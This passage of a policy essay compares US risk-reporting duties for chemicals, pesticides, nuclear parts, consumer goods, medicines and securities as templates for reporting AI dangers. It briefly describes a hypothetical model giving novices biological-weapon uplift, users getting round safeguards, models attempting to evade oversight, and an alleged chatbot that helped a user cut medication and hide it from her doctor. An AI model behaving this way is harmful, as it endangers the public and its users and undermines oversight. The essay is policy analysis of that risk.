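A company generally must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it in the United States. Section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires the company holding the registration to submit any further factual information about unreasonable adverse effects. The detailed rule, *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, relies largely on comparisons. A company has 30 days to report a toxicity study if the study shows harm in a different organ, at a lower dose, more often, in another species or by another route of exposure, compared with all the studies already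 submitted. A toxicologist can check for each of these differences without deciding whether the risk is "substantial".

Under a catch-all clause, the company must also report other information if it knows, or reasonably should know, that the information, if correct, might lead EPA to question the registration or its terms. The company therefore has to assume the finding is correct and consider how EPA might react. If it thinks a study contains a data or calculation error, it must get a written acknowledgement of the error from every author it can reasonably contact before discarding the result.

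The nuclear duty is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21. It covers companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply their safety-related parts. The process begins with a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design. A valve made of slightly different steel than ordered may break no safety regulation, but it has a reportable defect if the difference could seriously reduce the protection of the public.

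The company has 60 days from discovery to evaluate a deviation. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report within that time. Once it finds a defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to file a written report. A supplier that cannot evaluate the deviation must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it.

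Part 21 binds individuals as well as companies. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and remains responsible even after delegating the paperwork. The company must keep its evaluations of all deviations, including those it decided not to report, for at least five years, and inspectors may read them. Drafters of new disclosure laws should probably copy this rule before any other in Part 21, because it lets the regulator check decisions not to report.

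Part 21's definition of discovery is less worth copying. Discovery happens when the company completes the documentation that first identifies the deviation, so an engineer can know about a fault for weeks before the 60 days begin. Some of these details may change, since NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists two rules proposed in 2026 that affect Part 21.

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. Two of the four triggers listed in the U.S. Code are breaches of standards or rules. The other two are a defect that could create a substantial product hazard and an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, neither of which requires a breach. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*,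 a firm that is "truly uncertain" may first spend a reasonable time investigating.

Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* says an investigation should normally take no more than ten days, unless the firm can justify taking longer. After ten days, under *Section 1115.14* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the commission treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Weekends and holidays do not count. The Code also ordinarily allows up to five days for information to travel from an employee who understands it to the top of the firm. The 24-hour period for reporting may therefore start about three weeks after the first warning.

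| Duty | Trigger | Knowledge standard | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, TSCA 8(e) | Information pointing to a substantial risk | Information reasonably supports that conclusion | 30 calendar days; at once for emergencies | EPA |
| Pesticides, FIFRA 6(a)(2) | A study showing a new or worse effect, a reported incident, or other information that might affect the registration | For the catch-all, the company knows or reasonably should know | 30 days for studies; 15 days for an alleged human death | EPA |
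| Nuclear parts, Part 21 | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Information reasonably indicates a defect | Up to 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to inform an officer, then 2 days | NRC |
| Consumer goods, CPSA 15(b) | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Information reasonably supports that conclusion | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation | CPSC |

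None of these duties requires certainty. Their standard is close to New York's "reasonable belief", but it applies to a danger rather than an incident.

### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a very persistent synthetic chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 3M, which supplied the PFOA, told DuPont about a study that found eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that PFOA had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. According to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 account in *The New York Times Magazine*, two of seven babies born to women in the Teflon division had eye defects. DuPont moved women out of that work but did not give EPA the blood result.

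In 1984 the company found PFOA in tap water near the plant. By 1991 it had set its own drinking water guideline of one part per billion and knew that a local supply exceeded it, but the company did not report this to EPA either.

EPA eventually got the information from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a company landfill. Bilott found the records among documents DuPont had to hand over in the lawsuit and sent them to EPA in March 2001. EPA brought a complaint in July 2004, and a second that December over blood tests of twelve people who lived near the plant. DuPont maintained that it had followed the reporting rules and that PFOA had no known effects on human health.

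DuPont settled with EPA in December 2005 without admitting liability. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). DuPont paid a penalty of $10.25 million, which EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. The company also agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, including science education in local schools.

Critics compared the settlement with the maximum penalty and with DuPont's profits. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, put the maximum at about $313 million. At the original statutory rate of $25,000 a day, a single failure to report lasting from June 1981 to March 2001 would have carried a penalty of about $180 million. Rich wrote that the settlement was less than 2% of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. In EPA's defence, federal law generally sets a five-year time limit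 for seeking civil penalties, so a court might have awarded much less than the maximum for the oldest failures. But a company has little financial reason to report a danger if it expects to pay 2% of one year's profits, some twenty years later, and only if somebody finds the documents.

DuPont's argument about harm was weak for the 1981 result. PFOA in a fetus's blood is not an injury, but EPA's guidance lists birth defects among the effects that need little proof of exposure, and DuPont had the rat study as well as the blood result. The water result was less clear-cut. In June 1991, the year that result exceeded DuPont's guideline, EPA suspended its guidance on environmental contamination after companies considering an amnesty for late reports asked what it meant. EPA did not restore the guidance until June 2003. The statute still applied during those twelve years, as EPA says of the duty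 generally, but company lawyers had little official help interpreting it.

DuPont had its own guideline, however, and knew that people were drinking water that exceeded it. A frontier developer with a published framework will often be in a similar position. A statute could require disclosure whenever a company's own limit is exceeded. A company could then set its limit very high to avoid disclosure, so this should not be the only trigger.

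### Dual-use research in biology

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The research was lawful, and the US government had helped fund it. A federal advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details, but changed its mind after seeing revised versions. Both papers appeared in 2012.

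The government responded with rules for "dual use research of concern". These cover life-science research that can be reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that somebody could directly misuse to cause serious, widespread harm. From 2015, a policy for research institutions required scientists working with any of 15 listed agents and toxins to consider whether their project might produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease easier to transmit or a vaccine less effective. If so, they had to refer it to a review committee at their institution. They also had to keep watching for such effects during the work, so an unexpected result could bring an approved project back to the committee. The institution had 30 days after its review to notify the agency funding the work, and 90 days after identifying research of concern to send a draft plan for reducing the risk.

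This policy is the nearest existing parallel to the biological test, because the danger lies in what somebody else could do with the knowledge. TSCA deals with chemicals that injure people exposed to them, and its guidance does not discuss malicious users. But the policy worked mainly as a condition of federal funding, so a private company that took no federal money could ignore it. Scientists who flagged their own work also risked delay, extra conditions or the loss of the project, which gave them a reason to decide that the result was not reasonably foreseeable.

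A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational models that could help to design dangerous pathogens. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. The order also paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was ready. It allowed agencies to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. American oversight of dual-use research rests on executive policy alone, as did President Biden's order on AI test results, so it is a poor foundation for a duty to report AI dangers, though its method of continuing self-review is still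 useful.

### Vague thresholds and floods of reports

Companies have complained for decades that they cannot tell what section 8(e) covers. In 1993 EPA proposed new guidance on contamination, and 49 companies and trade associations commented. According to the Federal Register notice, they wanted "bright lines", a decision tree and a rule that information is reportable only if it shows that a chemical does present a substantial risk, not merely that it may. EPA added criteria and let companies use official safe levels as benchmarks, so a company does not have to report a chemical in groundwater at or below such a level. By 1995 Monsanto was calling the revised draft "a significant improvement".

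Benchmarks work for well-studied chemicals, but a chemical whose danger was just discovered has no official safe level, and AI has few agreed levels of any kind. The comparisons in the pesticide rule would suit AI better. The law could require a developer to report a model if, compared with those it has already reported, the model helps people with less training, gives more help, helps in a new field, or helps despite safeguards that used to work. An evaluator could judge most of these from the test data. The law would still need a general clause for dangers nobody had thought of, and that clause would be vague.

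A low threshold can also overwhelm the regulator with reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission openly accepts this risk, and its staff advise firms, "when in doubt, report." EPA has been more selective. Section 8(e) does not require a company to report what the agency already knows, and the guidance exempts findings that only confirm a well-established effect. The reporting burden on companies is modest. EPA estimated in 2003 that a first report takes 27 hours and a follow-up takes 5.

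The pesticide rule sorts incidents by severity. A company must report an alleged human death within 15 days. It can collect reports of other serious human injuries for 30 days, then has another 30 to submit them. It can collect minor incidents for 90 days, then has 60 to send a table of counts. A similar scheme would suit the dozens of losses of control that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged to California's attorney general. The company could report the worst individually and summarise the rest.

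EPA's pesticide rule covers people who have been exposed and may suffer a delayed effect. According to EPA's *Adverse Effects Reporting*, EPA dropped the requirement to report incidents where harm had not occurred but might later, in a notice in August 1998. The provision remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, which also lets EPA waive reporting requirements in writing. A legislature that cares about near misses might want to limit that power.

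The objection that reports would flood regulators is weaker for AI than for chemicals, because very few companies train frontier models and a regulator can ask them directly about an unclear report. But each company runs many tests, and reporting every slightly worrying score could still overwhelm a small office. As with pesticides, the threshold should depend on how much a result changes what is known about the risk, not on whether it looks bad in isolation.

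### The incentive not to test

A more serious objection is that a duty to report dangers may discourage companies from looking for them. Section 8(e) applies to someone who "obtains information", so a manufacturer that never runs a study has no study to report. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model firms deciding whether to pay for information about how dangerous their product is. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good news and withhold bad news. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so firms test less. When firms are not liable for the harm they cause, or are liable only for negligence, this loss of information can outweigh disclosure's benefit to consumers. Under strict liability, where firms pay for harm even if they were careful, the two rules have the same effect.

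This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much testing AI companies would give up. They have other reasons to test. A developer needs to know what its model can do to sell it, and will want to find a dangerous capability before a customer or journalist does. California's law also holds large developers to their published frameworks. But these are stronger reasons to test in general than to run any particular test. A company could keep its broad evaluations and drop the expensive trial with novices that is most likely to produce a reportable result.

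It could also run the trial and stop halfway, make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or leave the results unanalysed. The older regimes have partial answers to these tactics:

- Under the pesticide rule, a company that ends a study early must report that fact and the reason if the study is, or would have been, reportable.
- The same rule requires a report from an unfinished study once serious effects appear that the company can reasonably attribute to the pesticide and 30 days have passed.
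- EPA's chemical guidance counts information that a prudent person in the company's position would be expected to have.
- The consumer-product regulations assume, after ten days, that the firm has carried out a diligent investigation.

All of these duties depend on some sign of trouble or a study already under way. For a regulator to learn about dangers that nobody has studied, the law has to require the testing itself. Pesticide makers must submit safety data to register a product, so they cannot remain completely ignorant of its risks. TSCA lets EPA require testing of chemicals already on the market, but this can be very slow. An industry group proposed a study of one solvent, ethylene dichloride, in November 1996, and EPA signed the agreement to carry out testing in May 2003. A frontier model would probably be replaced several times during a delay that long.

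The best answer for AI seems to be a short list of required evaluations, with a duty to report all the results, good and bad. A company could no longer avoid reporting by skipping a listed test, because the regulator would notice the missing result. The reporting duty would still discourage some research outside the list, which is a reason to avoid automatic penalties for what a report reveals.

### The biological test under the older rules

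Suppose Congress applied each of these rules to AI models with as few changes as possible, and an evaluator at the company realized on 1 December that the model had greatly helped the novices.

The chemical rule would come closest to requiring a prompt report. Its guidance treats product research and development as a commercial purpose, so the model would not have to be on sale. The trial compared people with and without the model's help, so it would probably count as a controlled study, and the report would be due by 31 December. Any of the thirty people who understood the result would also have to report it, unless the company had a proper internal procedure. But the company could argue that the risk was not substantial while the model remained on its own servers, since EPA infers exposure from a chemical's presence in commerce. It could also argue that the danger comes from the criminal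 who uses the model. An AI statute should therefore state that reportable risks include theft and misuse.

If the law required permission to release the model, the pesticide duty would apply once the company sought it, and the company would have to include the result in its application. If the company already had permission, it would have 30 days to report a result like this about the same model. If it believed a data error had flawed the trial, it would need the evaluators to agree in writing.

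Part 21 would probably require nothing, because the model has not departed from any specification and nobody outside the company has bought it. If the developer had promised customers that the model would not give such help, and then found after delivery that it did, the developer would have 60 days to evaluate the problem. After that, a named officer would have to notify the regulator or risk a personal penalty.

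The consumer-product duty covers products in distribution, so it would not apply before release either. If the company ran the same test after release, it would normally have at most ten working days to decide whether the result was reportable. If it decided that the result was, it would have to report it within 24 hours.

Under the dual-use policy, the scientists would report the result to a review committee, which would inform the agency that funded the research. A private developer that funds its own research would have no such agency to inform.

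## Collecting reports of harm from products in use

Testing before sale misses some dangers because it involves too few people. A medicine that kills one patient in 20,000 will probably look safe in a trial of 3,000. Drug regulators therefore rely on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. Companies must pass on reports of harm to regulators for as long as they sell the drug. Most of the information comes from patients and doctors, whereas the duty to report chemical dangers mostly concerns studies. Many proposals for AI reporting copy the system for medicines, which fits some AI harms much better than others.

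### From a patient to the regulator

In the United States, the main rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. It requires the company that holds a drug's approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to promptly review reports of harm from any source, including foreign sources and unpublished papers. An adverse drug experience is any adverse event associated with the use of the drug, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdose, abuse, withdrawal and the drug's failure to work.

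By convention, a valid case report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. An age or initials can be enough to show that the patient is a real person, and under the rule, companies are to replace names with codes. A nurse's phone call about a 60-year-old man who had a seizure after taking a pill would count as a case, but an online post saying that the pill gives people seizures would not, because it doesn't point to a particular patient.

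The company then applies two tests. One is whether the event is serious, meaning that it results in death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also qualify if a doctor would judge that, without treatment, they might lead to one of those outcomes. But a reaction is not life-threatening merely because a more severe form might have killed the patient, so many near misses fall outside the definition.

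An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. An event can be unexpected even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it, so a company cannot avoid a fast report by saying that it predicted the problem.

The company must report an event that is serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must also investigate, and send anything new within another 15 days. If it can't find out more, it must keep a record of its attempts. This is sensible because the company can't use the usual excuse for delay, that it is still investigating. A firm that only packs or distributes the drug may send serious cases to the approval holder within five days instead of reporting to the FDA itself. A similar rule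 could cover businesses that build products on another company's AI model.

The company puts less urgent cases in periodic reports, which it files every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. FDA guidance limits these reports largely to cases that people in the United States reported spontaneously. In each periodic report, the company also analyses the 15-day reports and lists what it has done in response, such as starting a study or changing the label. The company must keep its records for ten years. If it fails to keep them or to report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

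The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* (IND stands for investigational new drug) covers drugs still in trials. The company running the trial has seven days from first receiving the information to report an unexpected death or life-threatening event that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, but the 15 days start only when the company determines that the case qualifies. The securities rule on cybersecurity incidents has the same weakness. The 15-day reports also go to every investigator testing the drug.

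### Why companies report without proof of cause

When a 70-year-old man with heart disease has a heart attack a week after starting a new drug, his doctor usually can't tell whether the drug caused it. The regulator can find out by comparing many such cases, but it would miss the pattern if every company discarded the cases it considered coincidences. The company also has the most to lose from a link between its drug and the harm, so it is the wrong party to decide which cases to discard.

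The rule makes reporting less risky for the company by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the company may deny it. An AI developer facing lawsuits from users' families would presumably want the same assurance.

In trials, a company reports an individual event only if some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. Trial patients are often very ill, and many have heart attacks or die for reasons unrelated to the drug. A trial also usually has a comparison group, so the company can check whether an event is more common among treated patients. One case can be enough evidence if the event is rare and known to be strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The FDA adopted this version of the rule in 2010, after companies sent it many individual reports that were of little use on their own.

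### Finding a signal

A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a drug may cause a particular reaction and warrants investigation. One of the simplest ways to find a signal is to calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs.

| | Reports naming the reaction | All reports | Share |
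|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The ratio is 2% divided by 0.2%, or 10. If the reaction made up the same share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, there would be 2 reports of it instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 128.

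The calculation does not include the number of patients who took the drug, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that they are ten times as likely to have the reaction. The 20 reports amount to one per thousand patients if 20,000 people took the drug and one per million if 20 million did, but the ratio is 10 in both cases.

The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated complaints. Suppose 500 of the drug's 1,000 reports were about nausea, and the company fixed the problem with a new coating. The same 20 cases would then be 4% of the remaining 500 reports and the ratio would be 20, although nobody's risk of the reaction had changed. The ratio can also be high because the illness being treated causes the reaction, or because a doctor and a patient both reported the same case.

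Publicity changes what people report and how quickly. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between a reaction and its report to the FDA. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median fell from about 328 days to 16 after the FDA issued an advisory. For varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, it fell from 173 days to 57. Reports may therefore surge after a warning only because doctors have started looking for the reaction.

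Many reports also lack basic details. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* analysed more than 10,000 reports to the FDA about a drug that cancer patients take, and only 29% of the cases had enough data to work out how long after treatment the reaction began.

A signal therefore only starts an investigation. Reviewers read the individual cases, look for a biological explanation and, if they can, arrange a proper study. The FDA can then require a new warning on the label, restrict who may receive the drug or move to withdraw its approval, though companies often withdraw the drug themselves first.

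The investigation can also clear the drug. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, recounts the case of Avandia, a best-selling diabetes drug. The FDA heavily restricted it in 2010 because a study had associated it with 47,000 heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure. In 2013 the agency lifted the restrictions after concluding that the drug did not raise the risk to the heart. By then Avandia's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges about several drugs, including one that it had withheld safety data on Avandia. A duty to hand over evidence of danger would mean little if it covered only dangers that later proved real.

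### How many reports are missing or late

Most side effects of medicines are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for reactions in a group of patients, and the review calculated the percentage in each that had not reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

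Serious reactions were somewhat less likely to go unreported in general practice, where the median under-reporting rate was 80% in the five studies that compared them with all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Applied to the 20 reports in the example above, the middle range would mean about 110 to 1,000 real cases. The studies covered very different drugs and settings, so the range isn't suitable as a multiplier, but it gives an idea of how poorly a raw count measures the real number of cases.

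These figures mainly reflect how often doctors report, which is voluntary in many countries, including the United States. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. A stricter duty on manufacturers would do little about this, because they can pass on only what they have been told.

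Manufacturers' compliance is better, though far from complete. In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million first reports of serious and unexpected events that companies sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. They compared the date the company said it had received the information with the date the FDA received the report. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) states that 160,383 reports, or 9.94%, missed the 15-day deadline, and that 40,464 of these late reports involved a death.

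Reports of deaths were more likely to be late. According to Andrews, 6.4% of them arrived 16 to 90 days after the company learned of the event, compared with 5.2% of other reports. Almost 6% took longer than 90 days, compared with 4% of other reports. The rule lets a company report first and send the details later, even though a death may take longer to document. The researchers could see no plausible practical reason for delays of months, but the study could not establish the companies' motives.

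It may also understate the problem, because the dates came from the companies. A company that misstated when it first heard of a case would look punctual, and one that wrongly classed a case as not serious would owe no 15-day report. The FDA has complained of both practices in letters to companies. Ma suggested encouraging patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA. Only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports were made that way in 2013. This seems a good idea for AI as well, since a direct report gives the regulator a date that the company cannot alter.

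A separate rule for medical devices covers some near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days for certain urgent events (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

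A 2025 study in *The BMJ* covered 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 65% were malfunction reports. Of the total, 600,497 (13.5%) were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* includes a higher figure in its opening line, over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but 685,094 of those had a missing or invalid manufacturer date.

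Unlike in the drug study, reports of deaths were late less often than reports of other events. Based on the published counts, about 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. A regulator could pursue so few firms individually, and the researchers wanted the FDA to send warning letters and follow them up, according to MedTech Dive. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could check every one, but a single evasive company could also hide a large share of the evidence.

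MedTech Dive describes a case of delayed reporting. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them was breaking down, and journalists later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA.

Regulators sometimes collect reports of harm without making them public. From the late 1990s the FDA let makers of some devices send periodic summaries of familiar problems in place of individual reports, and it left those summaries out of its public database. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the hidden one. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million reports.

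Summaries of minor or familiar events can save work, as they do under the pesticide rule, but they have to go into the same database as the individual reports. A surgeon who searched the public records in 2016 would have concluded that staplers almost never failed, and any reporting ratio calculated from those records would have been wrong.

### Chatbots and side effects

Harm to chatbot users has much in common with the side effects of drugs. Huge numbers of people use the same few products, the alleged harms recur, and most of them also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. At the world's average suicide rate, about 70,000 people in a group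 of 800 million would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. As with a heart attack in someone taking a drug, a single death after months of conversation with a chatbot therefore isn't enough to determine whether the product contributed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how to make this countable. Its question is how many of the conversations each year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. This defines the event and, unlike the reporting ratio, the group in which to look for it.

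AI developers are in a better position than drug companies to answer such a question, because they usually store the conversations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) concludes that accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of exposure, meaning how many people use a system and how. A developer could supply that information from its own records, but it generally does not know what happened to a user after the conversation ended. Drug regulators, by contrast, receive many reports of outcomes but have a poor count of users.

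A law could therefore require developers to search a sample of their conversations for specified harms, in addition to passing on complaints. An editorial published with the BMJ study similarly called active surveillance of routine health records essential for devices. Searching chatbot conversations would intrude on privacy, and most of the flagged conversations could be harmless. Lü's *31-Year-Old Engineer Dies After Trusting ChatGPT's Advice to Cut Medication* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic's Claude can flag 78% of potentially harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Anthropic built that check to catch misuse, but the same calculation applies to any rare event. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. People would have to read at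 least a sample of the flagged conversations before anyone published a rate of harm.

Lü's article is mainly about a lawsuit that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle, filed against OpenAI in October 2026. Wan had epilepsy and worried that her medicine would hurt her job prospects. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for reducing the dose, reassured her when she described symptoms, and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the model was an older version and newer ones recognise emergencies better. No court has decided the case.

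If the company that made Wan's epilepsy medicine received a report of her death, it would have to send the report to the FDA, because the rule covers events that result from stopping a drug. The company would have 15 days if the drug's label didn't already list such an event, and could otherwise wait for its next periodic report. OpenAI has no comparable duty in California, where one death of this kind is far below the threshold for a critical safety incident. The European duty to report serious incidents could cover a single death.

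Parts of the drug rule would have to change to work for chatbots. Because a developer can change the product every few weeks, a case report would have to record the exact model version and any instructions or stored memories that affected its answers. The regulator would also want to compare versions, as OpenAI's reply about an older version shows.

The drug rule tests whether an event is unexpected by comparing it with the drug's label. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a label is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. A developer could state in it that the model may give harmful medical advice, then treat every such case as expected. The drug rule partly prevents this by counting an event as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes. The FDA also reviews drug labels, whereas American AI developers don't need a regulator's approval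 for their safety documents. For AI, it would be safer to require a fast report of every death or serious injury that someone plausibly connects with a model's output, whatever the developer has published.

People may also fail to recognise that software caused a harm. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* searched the FDA's device reports for 2015 to 2019 and found 215 about products that consist of software alone, out of 5.1 million for all devices. There were fewer such products, and the search did not capture faults in software built into other devices. Still, people notice a broken pump more easily than a bad recommendation from a program, and a family may learn that a chatbot played a part in a death only by reading the conversations afterwards.

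Counting reports of harm hardly works for catastrophic capabilities. The rule of thumb for a signal requires three cases, but a regulator cannot wait for three engineered epidemics, and there would be no cases to count before the first. Even the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody died, warranted a full investigation on its own, much as an air crash does. For rare disasters, the useful parts of drug law are those that do not depend on counting, such as the trial rule under which a single unusual event can be reportable.

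### Proposals for AI

Several groups proposed adverse-event reporting for AI in 2025 and 2026. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that testing before release is limited because many risks of frontier models depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) also backed such a system.

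*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that regulators do not have to predict every danger if they define reportable events by their results, such as injury or financial loss. It recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Having both would solve part of the dating problem in the drug study, because a user's report could show that the company had known for months. The report acknowledges that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and says reporting is likely to work best where companies and regulators want to address the same risk.

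They seem mistaken to suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. Drug companies test their products for years and still have to report, because reports are meant to catch what the tests missed. Gailmard and colleagues' argument about context also supports this objection. A developer with a good testing record might reasonably be allowed to use a simpler form or file fewer periodic reports, but it should still have to report a death.

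In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, called for a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Center for Data Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists among the idea's other supporters. According to PYMNTS, U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

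The American Medical Association's proposals are closer to pharmacovigilance. According to HIT Consultant, the association asked Congress in April 2026 to require continuous safety monitoring and adverse-event reports for mental health chatbots, with rigorous standards for products aimed at minors. It also wanted to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review. A reviewed product could have an approved label, which would solve the problem with the test of unexpectedness. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to cover, because people confide in them whether or not the company offers them for that use.

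California has taken a small step towards collecting figures with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots (systems that people use for company or emotional support) signed in October 2025. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the company gets better at detecting distress, and it leaves out conversations in which the chatbot failed to detect any. A bill called the PAUSE Act would go further on prevention. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, it would require operators to have a system for responding to "credible crisis expressions" from users. To learn whether such systems work, a legislature should also ask operators to check a random sample of conversations and report the size of the sample and the number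 of failures they found.

### If the model were a medicine

The rule for approved drugs would not require the developer in the biological example to report its result. The test harmed nobody, so two of the four elements of a case report, a patient and an adverse event, are missing.

The trial rule comes much closer. It applies before a product is on sale, and it covers laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people exposed to the drug, as well as reactions in patients. Under an AI version, the developer would have 15 days to inform the regulator and would also have to tell any outside laboratory testing the model. But a biological weapon would mostly endanger people who don't use the model, so the rule would have to cover risks to them too. It should also count the 15 days from when the company receives the result, as the seven-day rule does.

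Suppose the company then releases the model with safeguards, and a user gets round them and obtains the same help, but loses interest before making anything. Under the drug rules this would not count as serious, because nobody was hurt. Under the device rule the failed safeguard would be a malfunction, and the company would have to report it within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to contribute to a death. Other users may be trying the same trick during those 30 days, so an AI law should set a shorter deadline for this kind of failure.

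## Telling investors about risks

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about dangers to the investment, including those that break no law, in documents that anyone can read. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this duty. In 2026 it began to apply to two more frontier AI developers, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Anthropic, when they listed their shares.

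### What a listed company must disclose

A listed company has to disclose what the SEC's rules and forms require, not everything its shareholders would like to know. Three of those requirements could lead a company to disclose an AI danger.

Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what companies' filings must contain. Its Item 105 calls for "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Companies include them in the prospectus for a share sale and in each annual report, and must give any material changes in quarterly reports. Item 105 discourages generic risks that would apply to any company. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

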